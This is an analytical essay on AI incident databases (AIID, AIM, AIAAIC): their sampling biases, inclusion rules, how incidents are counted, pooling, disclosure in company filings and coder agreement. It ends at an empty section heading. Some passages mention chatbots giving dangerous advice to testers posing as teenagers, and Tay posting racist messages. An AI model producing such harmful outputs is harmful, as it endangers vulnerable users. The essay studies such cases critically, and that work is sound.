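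Mengesha and colleagues report, based on AIID's correspondence with its contributors, that most submit incidents they happen to read about, though some set up keyword alerts or use machine translation to cover the foreign press. The contents of the database therefore depend partly on what a few people read and care about. For example, AIID has seven records about police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire from sound recordings. Richards and colleagues warn that this concentration may be due to a small team of editors who submitted many of the reports.

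The number of reports attached to an incident, which ranged from one to 58 in March 2025, has the same weakness as a measure of press attention. According to Richards and colleagues, one prolific submitter said they stop looking for articles when new ones add nothing or when they run out of time.

AIM has no submitters, so one person's interests can't shift its totals in this way. But AIM can't include a harm that no news outlet covers, whereas AIID also accepts court filings, academic articles and social media posts. Mengesha and colleagues think the two databases probably share many of their sources. So if both contain few reports of biased credit scores, the second database adds only weak support to the first.

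Both databases also reflect journalists' preference for surprising and controversial stories. Richards and colleagues note that AIID's reports were almost exclusively in English. Atherton's Balkan searches have since widened the range, but only for the places searched. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) examines how coverage of AI risks varies by country and political leaning, and any variation would carry over into a database built from the news.

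In *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, a post on AIID's blog, three George Washington University students tried to trace how press attention had changed over the years (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024). They grouped reports with similar text and plotted them on a two-dimensional map. There were few reports in 2015 and 2016, and many concerned robots, self-driving cars, and racism or sexism in search results. After 2018, reports on self-driving cars kept increasing while those on robots declined. By 2019 more of the reports dealt with topics such as predictive policing, and from 2023 generative AI dominated.

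The decline in robot stories could reflect a shift in journalists' focus, as Chen and colleagues suggest, but the map would look the same if robots had hurt fewer people or if AIID's submitters had lost interest in them. Chen and colleagues' explanation for 2022, when the database took in fewer reports than usual, is more convincing. They attribute the dip to a limitation in data collection, and without that explanation a reader could take 2022 for an unusually safe year.

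### Why the latest months look low

Harms also take time to become records. The AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* page links to a chart of reporting lag, which it defines as the time between an incident and the publication of the first report about it. The chart does not include the further delay between that publication and the day an editor creates the record.

The two delays together can be long. Atherton lists the incident dates of the records that AIID added between May and July 2026. Of the first 120 (Incidents 1471 to 1590), only 39 happened in those three months:

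| When the incident happened | Records |
|---|---|
| May to July 2026 | 39 |
| January to April 2026 | 31 |
| 2025 | 37 |
| 2020 to 2024 | 10 |
| No date given | 3 |

More than a third of these additions raised the totals for 2025 or earlier. For this reason, Giattino and colleagues warn readers of their chart that the counts for past years keep changing.

Suppose that 100 recordable incidents happen every month, and that editors have entered 40 of them by the end of the month, 70 six months later and 90 two years later. A chart drawn at the end of December 2026 would show 90 incidents for December 2024, 70 for June 2026 and 40 for December 2026. Incidents would seem to have fallen by more than half in two years, even though the same number happened every month.

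The chart of reporting lag has a related problem. An incident from last month can appear there only if someone reported it within a month, so recent incidents will always seem to come to light quickly.

Lag makes the newest totals too low, so it can hide a rise in the latest year or make it look smaller, but it can't explain one.

### Labor harms in two databases

Records of a particular kind of harm can also be hard to find, even after they have passed every filter. In *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, Ledford (2025) searched AIM and AIID for harms to workers, focusing on the United States, and tested whether a policymaker could use the results.

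Ledford searched AIM for incidents in the United States from January 1, 2023 through August 1, 2024 with "workers" tagged as an affected stakeholder, a tag AIM's software had assigned automatically. The search returned 600 incidents with 6,744 news reports.

AIID offered no way to filter for workers, so Ledford downloaded all 721 incidents then in the database, with the full text of their 3,545 reports. Ledford used trial searches for "labor," "jobs" and "worker" to find better terms and settled on seven: compensation, firing, hiring, scheduling, unemployment, worker death and workplace. These appeared in 266 reports from 126 incidents. Ledford then sorted the incidents by hand and kept 57.

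The share of matches that were about labor varied a lot by search term. "Scheduling" matched only six incidents, all about labor. "Hiring" matched 44, of which 21 were about labor, and "compensation" matched 33, of which 11 were. Many of the false matches concerned consumer settlements or staff changes inside AI companies.

It would be tempting to conclude that AIM holds ten times as many labor harms as AIID, but the two numbers measure different things:

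| | AIM | AIID |
|---|---|---|
| Incident dates | January 2023 to August 2024 | All years up to August 2024 |
| Country filter | United States | None |
| Who decided that a case was about labor | Software | Ledford, by reading |
| Threats that had not yet caused harm | Included | Excluded |
| Incidents about staff changes at AI companies | Could be included | Excluded |
| Result | 600 | 57 |

Of the 600 AIM incidents, 35% were future threats. The remaining 390 or so still aren't comparable with 57, because AIM's "workers" tag also covers people who build AI systems, such as engineers under pressure to finish a product. AIM can also split one event into several incidents, so a long dispute such as the Hollywood strikes over AI could become many.

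The 57 is too low for a different reason. An incident could make the list only if at least one of its reports contained one of the seven terms, so a courier hurt while following a routing app would be missing if every article mentioned only a "driver" and a "crash." Whether an incident had such a report also depended on how long the submitter had searched for articles. Ledford acknowledges that deciding which incidents counted as labor-related took considerable judgment, since many articles mention labor only in the background.

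Ledford concludes that neither database shows labor risks in enough detail, or reliably enough, to support policy on protecting workers. The study supports this conclusion well, but it can't show how common labor harms are because it has no outside source to compare the two databases with.

In AIM's breakdown by industry, future threats were especially common among worker incidents in arts and entertainment, at 70%, and Ledford suspects that the news overrepresents that sector. In construction, food, and travel and hospitality, AIM linked few or no incidents to workers. These low counts may mean that AI rarely harms workers in those industries, or that reporters write less about them than about workers in arts and entertainment.

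### Near-empty categories

Of the broad categories in the MIT tracker, "Socioeconomic & Environmental" has the fewest incidents. In an older version of the tracker, covering 2015 to 2025, the MIT AI Risk Initiative reported no more than three incidents in this category in any year. According to MIT slides published by NIST, the US standards agency, the category covers inequality and unemployment, the centralization of power, the devaluation of human creativity, governance failures, competitive pressure between developers, and environmental harm. Most incidents of harm from AI go unreported, according to the same slides.

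A reader can interpret an incident count by asking what it would be if the harm were common. If robotaxis killed pedestrians every week in San Francisco, there would be police reports, a named company and local news coverage, so there would be many records. A low count of such deaths is therefore good evidence that they are rare.

AIID's editors ask for a specific event and an identifiable system. If AI were steadily widening the gap between rich and poor, nobody could name the day it happened, the victims or the system responsible. AIID would contain almost no incidents of this kind whether or not AI was widening the gap, so the low count is almost no evidence either way.

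Economic harms do become records when someone turns them into a dispute. Atherton classed five of the 148 records from May to July 2026 as economic, employment, pricing or profiling harms, and 27 as scams and impersonation. The five concern alleged price-setting by algorithm, the scoring of job applicants, layoffs, a dispute over replacing workers, and rents. Cases like these involve a particular tool or decision that people can complain about.

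Coders' choices can also leave a category nearly empty. If the socioeconomic category had at most three incidents a year, it held no more than 30 from 2015 through 2024. Ledford found 57 labor-related incidents in the same database by August 2024, so unless some of them predate 2015, at least 27 must be in other categories. Many probably belong in those categories, since a coder could reasonably file a sexist hiring tool under discrimination and a warehouse accident under system failures. But a reader who checked only the socioeconomic category would conclude that AIID had almost nothing on work.

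Harm before deployment is another category with few records. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, which hosts the current version of the tracker, no more than a few percent of incidents in any year happened before a system was released. This is partly because AIID describes itself as a collection of harms from deployed systems. Disclosure must also matter, since few outsiders witness a failure inside a laboratory. The tracker advises readers to treat its patterns as indicative and to check them by other means, which for categories with few records would mean finding sources other than the news.

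### What a selected sample can teach

Defenders of incident databases can reply that nobody built them to count harms. The AI Incident Database's editors say they aim to help researchers and developers avoid repeating bad outcomes, and in August 2026 they published a case study on matching past incidents to planned uses of AI. A hospital about to buy a diagnostic tool can learn from an earlier failure without knowing how common such failures are. A sample chosen by journalists can still show how a harm unfolds and how people respond.

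Richards and colleagues tested a version of this reply on 962 AIID incidents and their 4,743 reports, downloaded in March 2025. They accept that the database has largely failed at its original purpose, because news stories rarely contain enough technical detail for engineers to learn from. A study of a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian did identify 24 sources of risk, but regulators had investigated that crash and published their findings, which is unusual.

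AIID tried to close the gap by inviting companies to respond to incidents, and in 2023 its editors began tagging reports that contained a response. Richards and colleagues found 163 tagged reports covering 48 incidents. Only five were the official statements AIID intended to collect, in which a developer or deployer publicly acknowledged the incident unprompted. One was Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its release. The official responses promised improvement but did not explain what the companies had learned. The other tagged reports were mostly quotations obtained by journalists or regulators, or reactions from victims, campaigners and lawmakers.

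Richards and colleagues therefore used the database to study how people react when AI does harm. A main finding is that having an identifiable company to blame does not bring more accountability. Incidents in which the same organization built and ran the system made up 45% of the database but only 33% of the incidents with a tagged response. Incidents in which neither the developer nor the deployer was known, usually deepfakes, made up 9.4% of the database but 29% of the incidents with a tagged response.

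The 33% is 16 of 48 incidents, and 45% would have been about 22. A gap that size would arise by chance more than one time in ten. The deepfake result is too large to be due to chance, but an anonymous deepfake maker can't issue an official response, so every tagged response in that group must have come from someone else. The result shows people protesting about deepfakes rather than companies avoiding accountability.

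The filters also distort this comparison between reactions to deepfakes and reactions to Tesla crashes, because public protest helps a harm reach the news. Suppose that students at 100 schools circulate fake nude images, and that parents protest publicly at ten of them. The press covers nine of those ten schools, and nine of the 90 where parents kept quiet. The database then holds 18 cases, half of them with protests, although parents protested at only 10% of the schools. Tesla crashes come to light through police reports whether or not anyone protests, so the database would exaggerate how much more strongly people react to deepfakes.

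Richards and colleagues treat an incident without a tagged response as one that drew no response, but for some incidents the submitter may have stopped searching before finding one.

Their descriptions of single cases are much more reliable. In Westfield, a parent wrote to other parents demanding a stronger reaction, and a group of them then published an account of their dealings with the school. The principal promised to raise awareness. One of the students, aged 14, started a charity and met lawmakers in Washington with her mother. New Jersey committed to drafting a law against such images, and two members of Congress reintroduced a federal bill.

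Westfield is untypical because the press selects which cases to report, and a school where the parents stayed silent would probably not be in the database. The case still shows that a harm with no known developer or deployer can lead to legislation, and that the victims' families can drive the process. Researchers would have to survey schools to find out how often they ignore such images.

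## What counts as one incident

The Westfield case is one record in AIID, although it involved fake images of several students. Counting by victim or by image would have given a higher number. Every total in an incident database depends on choices like this and on the wording of the rule for including reports.

### Three inclusion rules

Atherton and McGregor define an AIID incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and implicates an AI system. The word "alleged" means that editors need a source for the essential facts, but not confirmation from a court or regulator.

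"Near harm" includes events in which nobody got hurt, as long as something outside the AI system prevented the harm. If a robot moves dangerously and a worker cuts the power, that is a near harm, but it usually isn't if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down. A factory that fitted its robots with an automatic shutdown would therefore produce fewer records, even if the robots malfunctioned just as often.

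The word "event" excludes risks that have not yet led to anything. By 2022 a backlog of reports about such risks had built up in AIID's review queue, so McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, introduced a separate category called "issues." One of their examples is a news story about an AI "prosecutor" under development in China. They thought harm was inevitable, but none had happened yet, so the story did not count as an incident.

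AIM has a longer definition. According to the OECD, an incident occurs when the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

- injury or damage to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

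AIM classifies near misses as hazards, along with the warnings that AIID calls issues. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes a plan to align AIID's issues with the OECD's hazards, but the October 2026 edition of the AIID guide still uses the issue category and counts near harms as incidents.

In AIM, the line between incident and hazard also depends on how journalists wrote the story. A language model classifies each article about an event, and AIM gives the event the most common label. If one article describes a harm and two describe a danger, AIM lists the event as a hazard.

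AIAAIC has the widest scope of the three. As its full name indicates, it covers algorithms and automation as well as AI, and controversies as well as incidents. Something can be a controversy if people object to it, even if nobody was harmed. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) reprints an entry about My AI, Snapchat's chatbot. In August 2023 it posted an unintelligible two-toned image, which some users mistook for a photo of their own wall or ceiling. Snap blamed a software glitch.

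Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus as of July 2025 on how to define an AI incident and adopted their own working definition, which counts near misses.

### Four borderline cases

Suppose testers pose as a distressed teenager and get a chatbot to give dangerous advice. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to leave out failures that occur only in testing, so under the AIID rule this is an issue rather than an incident. AIM counts it as a hazard because a real teenager could get the same answer. AIAAIC could list it as a controversy if the press covered it.

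Editors have not always applied the AIID rule this strictly. Three of the chatbot records that Mengesha and colleagues found in AIID for 2025 were reports of safety tests. An older record covers a 2020 study in which Stanford researchers ran five companies' speech recognition systems on interviews. On average, the systems got 35% of Black speakers' words wrong, compared with 19% of white speakers' words. Allmendinger and colleagues treat researchers who test a product already on the market as its deployers, so they count such a test as an incident.

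Under the AIID rule, the AI system must have helped cause the harm. If authors sue a company for copying their books to train a model, the system was only the reason for the copying, so Atherton and McGregor advise editors to leave such stories out. The case could qualify if the finished model printed whole pages of the books for its users, because its output would then be part of the harm. The OECD's definition includes the "development" of an AI system and breaches of intellectual property law, so the same lawsuit can be an incident in AIM.

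In the third case, from the AIID guide, a scammer clones a relative's voice, and a bank employee steps in as the victim is about to transfer the money. AIID counts this as an incident, but under AIM's definitions it is a hazard. The fourth case is the Snapchat image. AIID's guide says annoyance and product failure are not enough to make something an incident, and the image does not seem to involve any of the OECD's four harms.

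| Case | AIID | AIM | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety test draws out a harmful answer | Issue | Hazard | Possible controversy |
| Lawsuit over copying books to train a model | Outside its scope | Incident | Probable controversy |
| Bank employee stops a voice-clone scam | Incident | Hazard | Probable incident |
| Chatbot posts a strange image | Probably excluded | Probably excluded | Recorded |

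On this reading, AIID and AIM each count a different one of the four cases as an incident, and AIAAIC could include all four.

### One event or many

Once a case qualifies, an editor has to decide where it begins and ends. AIID adds later developments, such as a lawsuit or a fine, to the original record, but it can be hard to say what the original event was.

Paeth and colleagues use the Dutch childcare benefits scandal to show how hard it can be to draw the boundary of an incident. Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Families faced severe financial burdens, and many children went into foster care. It isn't clear exactly when the algorithm entered the process or when the harm ended. Editors could count the scandal as one incident or count each family separately, and AIID records it as one.

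Neither choice gives a sensible count. Entered as one record, the scandal adds as much to the total as the bus that hit a wall in Toyooka, and all of its harm is assigned to a single year. But if editors had added a separate record for each of even 5,000 families to a database of 1,460, more than three-quarters of the records would concern one benefits scheme in one country.

Car crashes raise a different problem. AIID has separate records for accidents involving the same vehicle model, such as one where a car braked unexpectedly on a highway and another where a car misread a stop sign. But often the sources give no technical details, and investigators report a group of crashes without describing each one. Ten crashes can become ten records if local papers cover them separately, or may become one if they are reported in a single announcement.

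Disinformation campaigns can last for years and cross many borders. AIID has a record for Russia's use of AI to erode Western support for Ukraine, and a separate one for a deepfake of Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president. Atherton and McGregor allow both kinds of record when the smaller event has its own date, victim or consequence, though they warn editors against creating a record for every post. This is reasonable for someone searching the database, but when the records are added up, a deepfake can count once by itself and again as part of its campaign.

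AIID seems to have changed how it treats harms to society as a whole. In 2024, Paeth and colleagues wrote that it indexes such harms even if no individual could point to an injury, for instance when a recommendation system amplifies misinformation. Under the 2026 guide, a claim of this kind is an issue rather than an incident unless editors can trace it to identifiable events. Some harms that qualified as incidents a few years ago may therefore not qualify today.

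### Variants

AIID also has a category for repeated events, the "variant," which is a separate event that involves the same AI system as a known incident, has similar causes and does similar harm. McGregor and colleagues introduced it in December 2022, shortly after the release of ChatGPT. They expected generative AI incidents to rise sharply because one system can repeat the same mistake for millions of users. They hoped to build large collections of inputs that had led to harm, which developers could use for testing.

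Variants don't count as new incidents, so the classification affects the total. Suppose a translation app gives 50 users the same insulting translation, and each case reaches AIID. The total rises by one if editors file the other 49 as variants of the first, or by 50 if they create a new incident for each case. Atherton and McGregor let editors create a new incident when merging would hide different actors, places or official responses, so an editor could defend either choice.

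Missing information about the system involved can raise the incident count. If the sources don't identify the system in one of two similar events, editors can't tell whether both involved the same system. Atherton and McGregor advise editors to link the two as related incidents rather than combine them, so both count.

### How AIM splits a long story

AIM uses software, with no editor, to determine whether two articles are about the same event. The OECD chose the four-day window to catch the peak of press coverage. This works well for a crash that is in the news for two days, but many AI harms stay in the news for much longer.

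Take an invented case in which police arrest a man because of a false face-recognition match:

| Date | What the press reports | AIID | AIM, if the software finds no match |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 3 | The arrest | New record | New record |
| May 20 | The man sues the city | Added to the record | Second record |
| September 9 | The city settles | Added to the record | Third record |
| December 1 | A magazine describes five such arrests, including this one | Added to the record | Fourth record |
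| Total | | 1 | 4 |

AIM tries to regroup events split from the same incident. The software compares each new event's summary with those already in AIM and selects the ten most similar, and a language model then decides whether any of them belong together. If the model grouped the lawsuit with the settlement but left out the magazine article, the arrest would have two records.

The magazine article is a composite report, meaning it describes a pattern but the database stores it as one incident. Mengesha and colleagues found many composite reports in AIM, along with many duplicates. In one search for chatbot cases from 2025, they found three individual cases among 77 matches.

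The splitting also distorts comparisons between kinds of harm, because some harms stay in the news longer. Suppose ten delivery robots hit pedestrians and ten people are arrested after false matches. Each collision gets one day of coverage, and each arrest is followed by a lawsuit that AIM fails to match to it. AIM would count ten collision incidents and 20 arrest incidents.

### Comparing the totals

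In the spring of 2026, Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents in AIID, and 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in AIM. AIM's count is about six times AIID's, or ten times if you include hazards, but the difference doesn't necessarily mean that AIM has found more incidents.

Both ratios compare counts that cover different kinds of events. AIID's 1,460 includes near harms, which AIM would file as hazards. Adding AIM's hazards overcorrects, because they include the warnings and vulnerabilities that AIID lists separately as issues. AIM also has duplicates and composite reports, and it accepts harms from AI development that AIID leaves out. Still, AIM's news feed covers far more than AIID's submitters can read, so some of the gap must be incidents that AIID missed.

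Mengesha and colleagues argue that so much harm goes unreported that even a database that overcounts some incidents probably gives a reasonable lower bound. This is convincing for private harms such as dangerous chatbot conversations, where the missing cases far outnumber any duplicates. The argument is weaker for harms that nearly always reach the press. If robotaxis killed three people in a year and each death led to a lawsuit, AIM could show six deaths, so its count would not be a lower bound.

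### Pooling the databases

The most detailed attempt to make the three collections comparable came in November 2026. Allmendinger and colleagues processed the September 1 version of AIID and the September 8 versions of AIAAIC and AIM in five steps. Language models made the judgments, following written instructions.

1. Pooling: they joined records that shared an AIID number or a link to the same article.
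2. Screening: for each AIM event that neither AIID nor AIAAIC covered, a model checked whether harm had occurred and whether an AI system was part of how it came about. Spyware and ordinary software failures did not qualify.
3. Clustering: software gathered records dated within 45 days of each other that had similar titles and summaries.
4. Splitting: a model divided each cluster into incidents. It joined reports of the same occurrence or continuous episode, as well as responses to it, and kept apart separate occurrences of the same kind, trend pieces, and the same harm by different companies.
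5. Checking: the model could merge two records from AIID or AIAAIC only after comparing them as a pair. Whenever it judged a pair to be the same incident, two more runs checked the verdict, and the majority decided.

In doubtful cases, the model had to keep records separate because "a missed merge leaves a duplicate, whereas a wrong merge erases an incident."

The result is 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026, of which 2,872 come from AIID and AIAAIC combined and 6,129 come from AIM.

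The rule for doubtful cases makes sense for studying individual incidents, since a duplicate does less harm than a lost case. But it raises the total, and so does the checking step, because only the model's "same" verdicts were checked twice. The 45-day limit is much longer than AIM's four days, but a settlement in September could still be counted as a separate incident from an arrest in March, unless the two records shared an article or a later check caught the pair. Allmendinger and colleagues measured how well their coders agreed on the labels but published no such test for the grouping, so nobody knows how many duplicates are left. If one in ten of the AIM incidents were a duplicate, the total would be about 8,400.

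The 9,001, which include the Snapchat image, don't all meet the same definition of an incident, either. The screen for actual harm applied only to AIM, so near harms from AIID and controversies from AIAAIC were also counted.

Allmendinger and colleagues don't say how many incidents the databases share, but other figures limit the possible overlap. AIID's newest ID number in mid-November was 1828, so AIID can account for at most 1,828 of the 2,872 incidents that human editors collected. At least 1,044, more than a third, must come from AIAAIC alone. AIM already listed 9,218 incidents in the spring, but only 6,129 remain as incidents found in AIM alone. Some 3,000 or more must have failed the screen, been duplicates, or matched a record in AIID or AIAAIC. The published totals don't show how many fall into each group. This matters a lot because a match confirms that an incident belongs in the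 count, while a failed screen removes it.

Even so, much of AIM's lead over the edited databases looks real. After the screening and merging, AIM still contributed more than twice as many incidents as AIID and AIAAIC combined, so more than half of AIM's incidents would have to be leftover duplicates for the gap to close.

### Start dates and record dates

Each pooled incident also needed a date. Allmendinger and colleagues used the date the harm began when the sources reported it, as they did for 4,276 of the 9,001 incidents. For the rest, they used the record date, under which the database lists the incident. In AIID and AIAAIC this is normally the date of the event, though AIAAIC often gives only a month or a year, whereas in AIM it is the day the news report came out.

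For incidents with both dates known, the record date came a median of 117 days after the start date. The gap was five days or less for a quarter of these incidents and 485 days or more for another quarter.

The quartiles of these gaps imply that at least a third of these incidents would fall in a later year if dated by record instead of by start. A gap of 485 days always crosses a New Year, and a gap of 117 days crosses one about a third of the time if harms start evenly through the year. The true share may be a little lower, because Allmendinger and colleagues use January 1 when only the start year is known, which artificially lengthens some gaps. This also puts too many incidents in the first quarter of each year.

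The choice of date made little difference to the finding on whether companies had warned investors about a type of harm before it happened. Of the incidents that could be tested, 50% belonged to a type that the company had disclosed neither before the incident nor in its next regular filing. Dating every incident by its record date lowers this share to 47%. A chart of incidents per year would change much more.

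### How often companies report their own incidents

Companies whose shares trade in the United States must disclose material risks to investors in filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and they can face legal action if those filings are misleading. Allmendinger and colleagues matched the pooled incidents to 18,229 filings by 328 companies. Of the 9,001 incidents, 2,230 involved at least one of these companies, and for 1,901 of those there were filings from both before and after the incident.

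Companies reported the incident in a filing in only 33 of the 1,901 cases (1.7%), even though the study also counted filings that reported only a consequence, such as a recall or lawsuit, as long as the incident was recognisable. But the study did not cover blog posts and press statements, where companies also admit to failures, and a single incident may be too small to matter to investors in a company the size of Alphabet. The figure fits with the handful of unprompted official statements that Richards and colleagues found in AIID.

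In their filings, companies were better at naming risks in general. The filings covered the type of harm in 67% of system failures, such as crashes and wrong answers, but in only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. These figures depend on the unit of comparison, as incident counts do. When Allmendinger and colleagues sorted harms into 24 types, they found that the company had never disclosed the harm in 50% of incidents. That share fell to 42% when they used seven broad domains and to 26% when they accepted a warning about any AI harm.

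The 1,901 matched incidents are also not representative of the 9,001 pooled incidents. Deliberate misuse, such as scams and deepfakes, makes up 43% of the pooled incidents but only 8% of the matched ones, largely because the sources often don't name an organisation that built or used the system. The matched set also excludes private companies, including OpenAI, which Allmendinger and colleagues link to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

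## How categories and severity scores are assigned

After an editor decides that the Dutch benefits scandal is one incident, a coder classifies the type of harm and its severity. Coders use a taxonomy, a list of categories with definitions, which in practice works like a questionnaire. The coder reads the reports and answers a fixed set of questions, mostly by choosing from a short list. Charts of AI incidents by type or severity are counts of those answers, so they depend on which questions the coders were given and on whether two coders would answer them the same way.

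### Three questionnaires

The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* has three entries: one about harm, one about technical causes and one that a language model fills in.

Under CSET's harm taxonomy, explained in *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), an AI harm needs a person or thing that suffered (or could well have suffered) harm, an AI system, and a direct link between that system's behavior and the harm. Coders then separate tangible harm, such as injury, financial loss or property damage, from intangible harm, such as discrimination or a violation of rights. Intangible harm is harder to verify because outsiders usually can't observe it directly.

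For tangible harm, CSET's coders also record whether the harm happened, nearly happened, or was only possible. If a self-driving car runs a red light and hits a pedestrian, that is a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps clear, it is a near miss, and if the crossing is empty, it is an issue. The coders don't make this distinction for intangible harm because news reports rarely contain enough detail.

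The definition of AI matters as much as the definition of harm. For decades, doctors used a formula for kidney function that included a multiplier for race and understated the risk to Black patients. AIID has a record of it, but it isn't an AI harm under CSET's rules, which don't count a fixed formula as AI.

The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy (GMF) covers what an AI system was for, what technology it used and what went wrong technically. News stories seldom explain the technical failure, so coders mark each answer as "known" or "potential" and save the passage and reasoning behind it. An analyst can then count only the known causes or add the potential ones, and see how much a result depends on guesswork. According to Paeth and colleagues, GMF fits poorly when people misuse a system that works. If a scammer clones a voice with software that performs as designed, there is no technical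 failure to record.

The language model classifies each incident using the MIT AI Risk Initiative's taxonomies. It assigns one of seven risk domains and one of 24 subdomains, and records whether a human or an AI caused the harm, whether the harm was intentional, and whether it happened before or after deployment. It also picks a risk level from the EU AI Act, the European Union's law on AI (minimal, limited, high or unacceptable), and scores each type of harm from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The MIT AI Risk Initiative recently added psychological harm, epistemic harm and child sexual exploitation to the previous ten types of harm.

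### One scandal under all three

The Dutch case, Incident 101, has codes from all three taxonomies. The CSET entries in this table come from the AI Incident Database's *Incident 101* and from Hoffmann and Frase. The GMF and MIT entries come from applying each taxonomy's definitions to the same facts, and another coder could reasonably choose differently.

| Taxonomy | Question | Dutch benefits case |
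|---|---|---|
| CSET | Tangible harm? | Yes, financial loss |
| CSET | Intangible harm? | Yes, unequal treatment |
| CSET | On what basis? | Nation of origin, citizenship, immigrant status |
| CSET | Sector? | Public administration |
| GMF | Goal? | Detecting fraud (known) |
| GMF | Method? | A self-learning model (known) |
| GMF | Failure? | Treating a second nationality as a risk factor (known); skewed training data (potential) |
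| MIT | Domain and subdomain? | Discrimination and toxicity; unfair discrimination |
| MIT | Cause? | AI, unintentional, after deployment |
| MIT | EU risk level? | High |

The CSET coding describes a government agency that pushed families into debt and treated immigrants worse than others. The GMF coding describes the same event as an engineering problem with a badly chosen input and omits the families. Under MIT's domains, it is a case of discrimination that looks equivalent to a chatbot insulting someone unless the analyst also checks the severity scores.

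MIT's choice of a single subdomain also discards a lot of information. A coder could have filed the case under lack of transparency, since a CSET annotator noted that sources described the model as a black box, or under governance failure. Either choice would be defensible and would move the incident to a different bar in the chart. Many children went into foster care, and the original ten severity headings had no obvious place for the effect on them. The psychological heading now covers it, so a coder can add a new harm to the same record without any new information.

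A missing fact can also change an incident's category. Allmendinger and colleagues wrote their own tie-break rules for MIT's subdomains. Under these rules, a fake political video belongs to "disinformation" if a campaign, a state or a named political group produced or spread it, and to "false or misleading information" if it is a single fake whose maker nobody has identified. The first subdomain is in the misuse domain and the second is in the misinformation domain, so if a reporter later traces the video to a campaign, the incident changes domain although the harm is the same.

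### Measuring agreement

The simplest way to check a set of codes is to have two people code the same incidents separately and count how often they match, a measure called exact agreement. It makes coders look more reliable than they are, because two people choosing codes at random would also match fairly often.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard formula:

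κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement you would expect if each coder kept their own overall mix of answers but handed them out at random. Suppose two coders each decide whether 100 incidents involved intangible harm:

| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: yes | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| First coder: no | 15 | 35 | 50 |
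| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

They match on 75 incidents, so p_o is 0.75. By chance, both would say yes 0.50 × 0.55 = 27.5% of the time and both would say no 0.50 × 0.45 = 22.5% of the time, so p_e is 0.50. Kappa is (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. On a widely used scale, 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair," 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate," 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect," though these labels are only a convention.

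Kappa can be low even when coders agree on most incidents, if one answer is rare. Suppose two coders review 100 incidents. Both say yes to one, each says yes to four that the other rejects, and both say no to the remaining 91. They match on 92 incidents, but would be expected to match on 90.5 by chance, so kappa is only 0.16. If one coder said no every time, kappa would be zero however often the two matched.

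This happened in *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of social media comments about AI harms. Two annotators checked the output of an automated pipeline, and kappa fell to 0.000 for some tasks. The paper therefore also reports Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. AC1 is 0.91 for the 92-match example, but that offers little reassurance about the rare category, because the coders agreed on only one of the nine incidents that at least one of them marked yes.

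Severity scores need a further adjustment because they are ordered. If one coder gives an incident a 2 and another gives it a 3, they nearly agree, but ordinary kappa treats this as harshly as a 1 against a 5. Quadratic weighted kappa squares the gap between the two scores, so a gap of one point costs 1 and a gap of three points costs 9:

weighted κ = 1 − (average squared gap observed) / (average squared gap expected by chance)

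Take ten invented incidents:

| Incident | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coder | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Second coder | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The coders give the same score to six incidents and are one point apart on four, so the average squared gap is 0.4. Pairing their scores at random would give an average squared gap of 3.3. Weighted kappa is 1 − 0.4/3.3 = 0.88, while ordinary kappa is 0.48.

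If the second coder had given the last incident a 1, the two coders would still match on six incidents, but weighted kappa would fall to 0.40. With ten incidents, a single wide disagreement can cut weighted kappa by more than half.

### Where human coders disagree

CSET's annotators agreed most consistently about deaths and disagreed more often about intangible harm. Hoffmann and Frase give the example of a Scottish soccer club whose automated camera kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball. Some people would call this an inconvenience, while others might say it harmed the referee or the fans by causing them distress.

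The CSET team repeatedly revised its definitions, examples and procedures. Paeth and colleagues report that this reduced the variation between annotators but did not remove it, partly because people bring their own cultural and personal experience to the reports. That seems right, and it suggests that a better codebook can reduce disagreement over categories like these only up to a point.

Other groups have had mixed results. For *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), two coders independently labeled 150 of 1,331 child-related incidents. Their agreement was acceptable on the category of harm but only moderate on how the system had failed, which fits the idea that it is easier to tell what happened than why. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), by contrast, the three coders disagreed most about harm. But they coded only five incidents, and two of them had much less background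 in classifying harm than the third.

Agreement between CSET's annotators should be possible to calculate, because two annotators independently classified every incident and AIID hosts individual annotators' codes as separate taxonomies, including *CSETv1_Annotator-1* and *CSETv1_Annotator-3*. AIID lists the questions without an agreement score. Calculating one would require deciding whether "maybe" is a separate category or a midpoint between "yes" and "no," which can change kappa considerably. It would also require knowing whether annotators revised their codes during peer review, since agreement is higher after discussion than before it.

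CSET annotated nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024, then stopped. Most AIID records therefore have no CSET codes, so an analyst charting the whole database has to rely on the language model.

### MIT's pilot study

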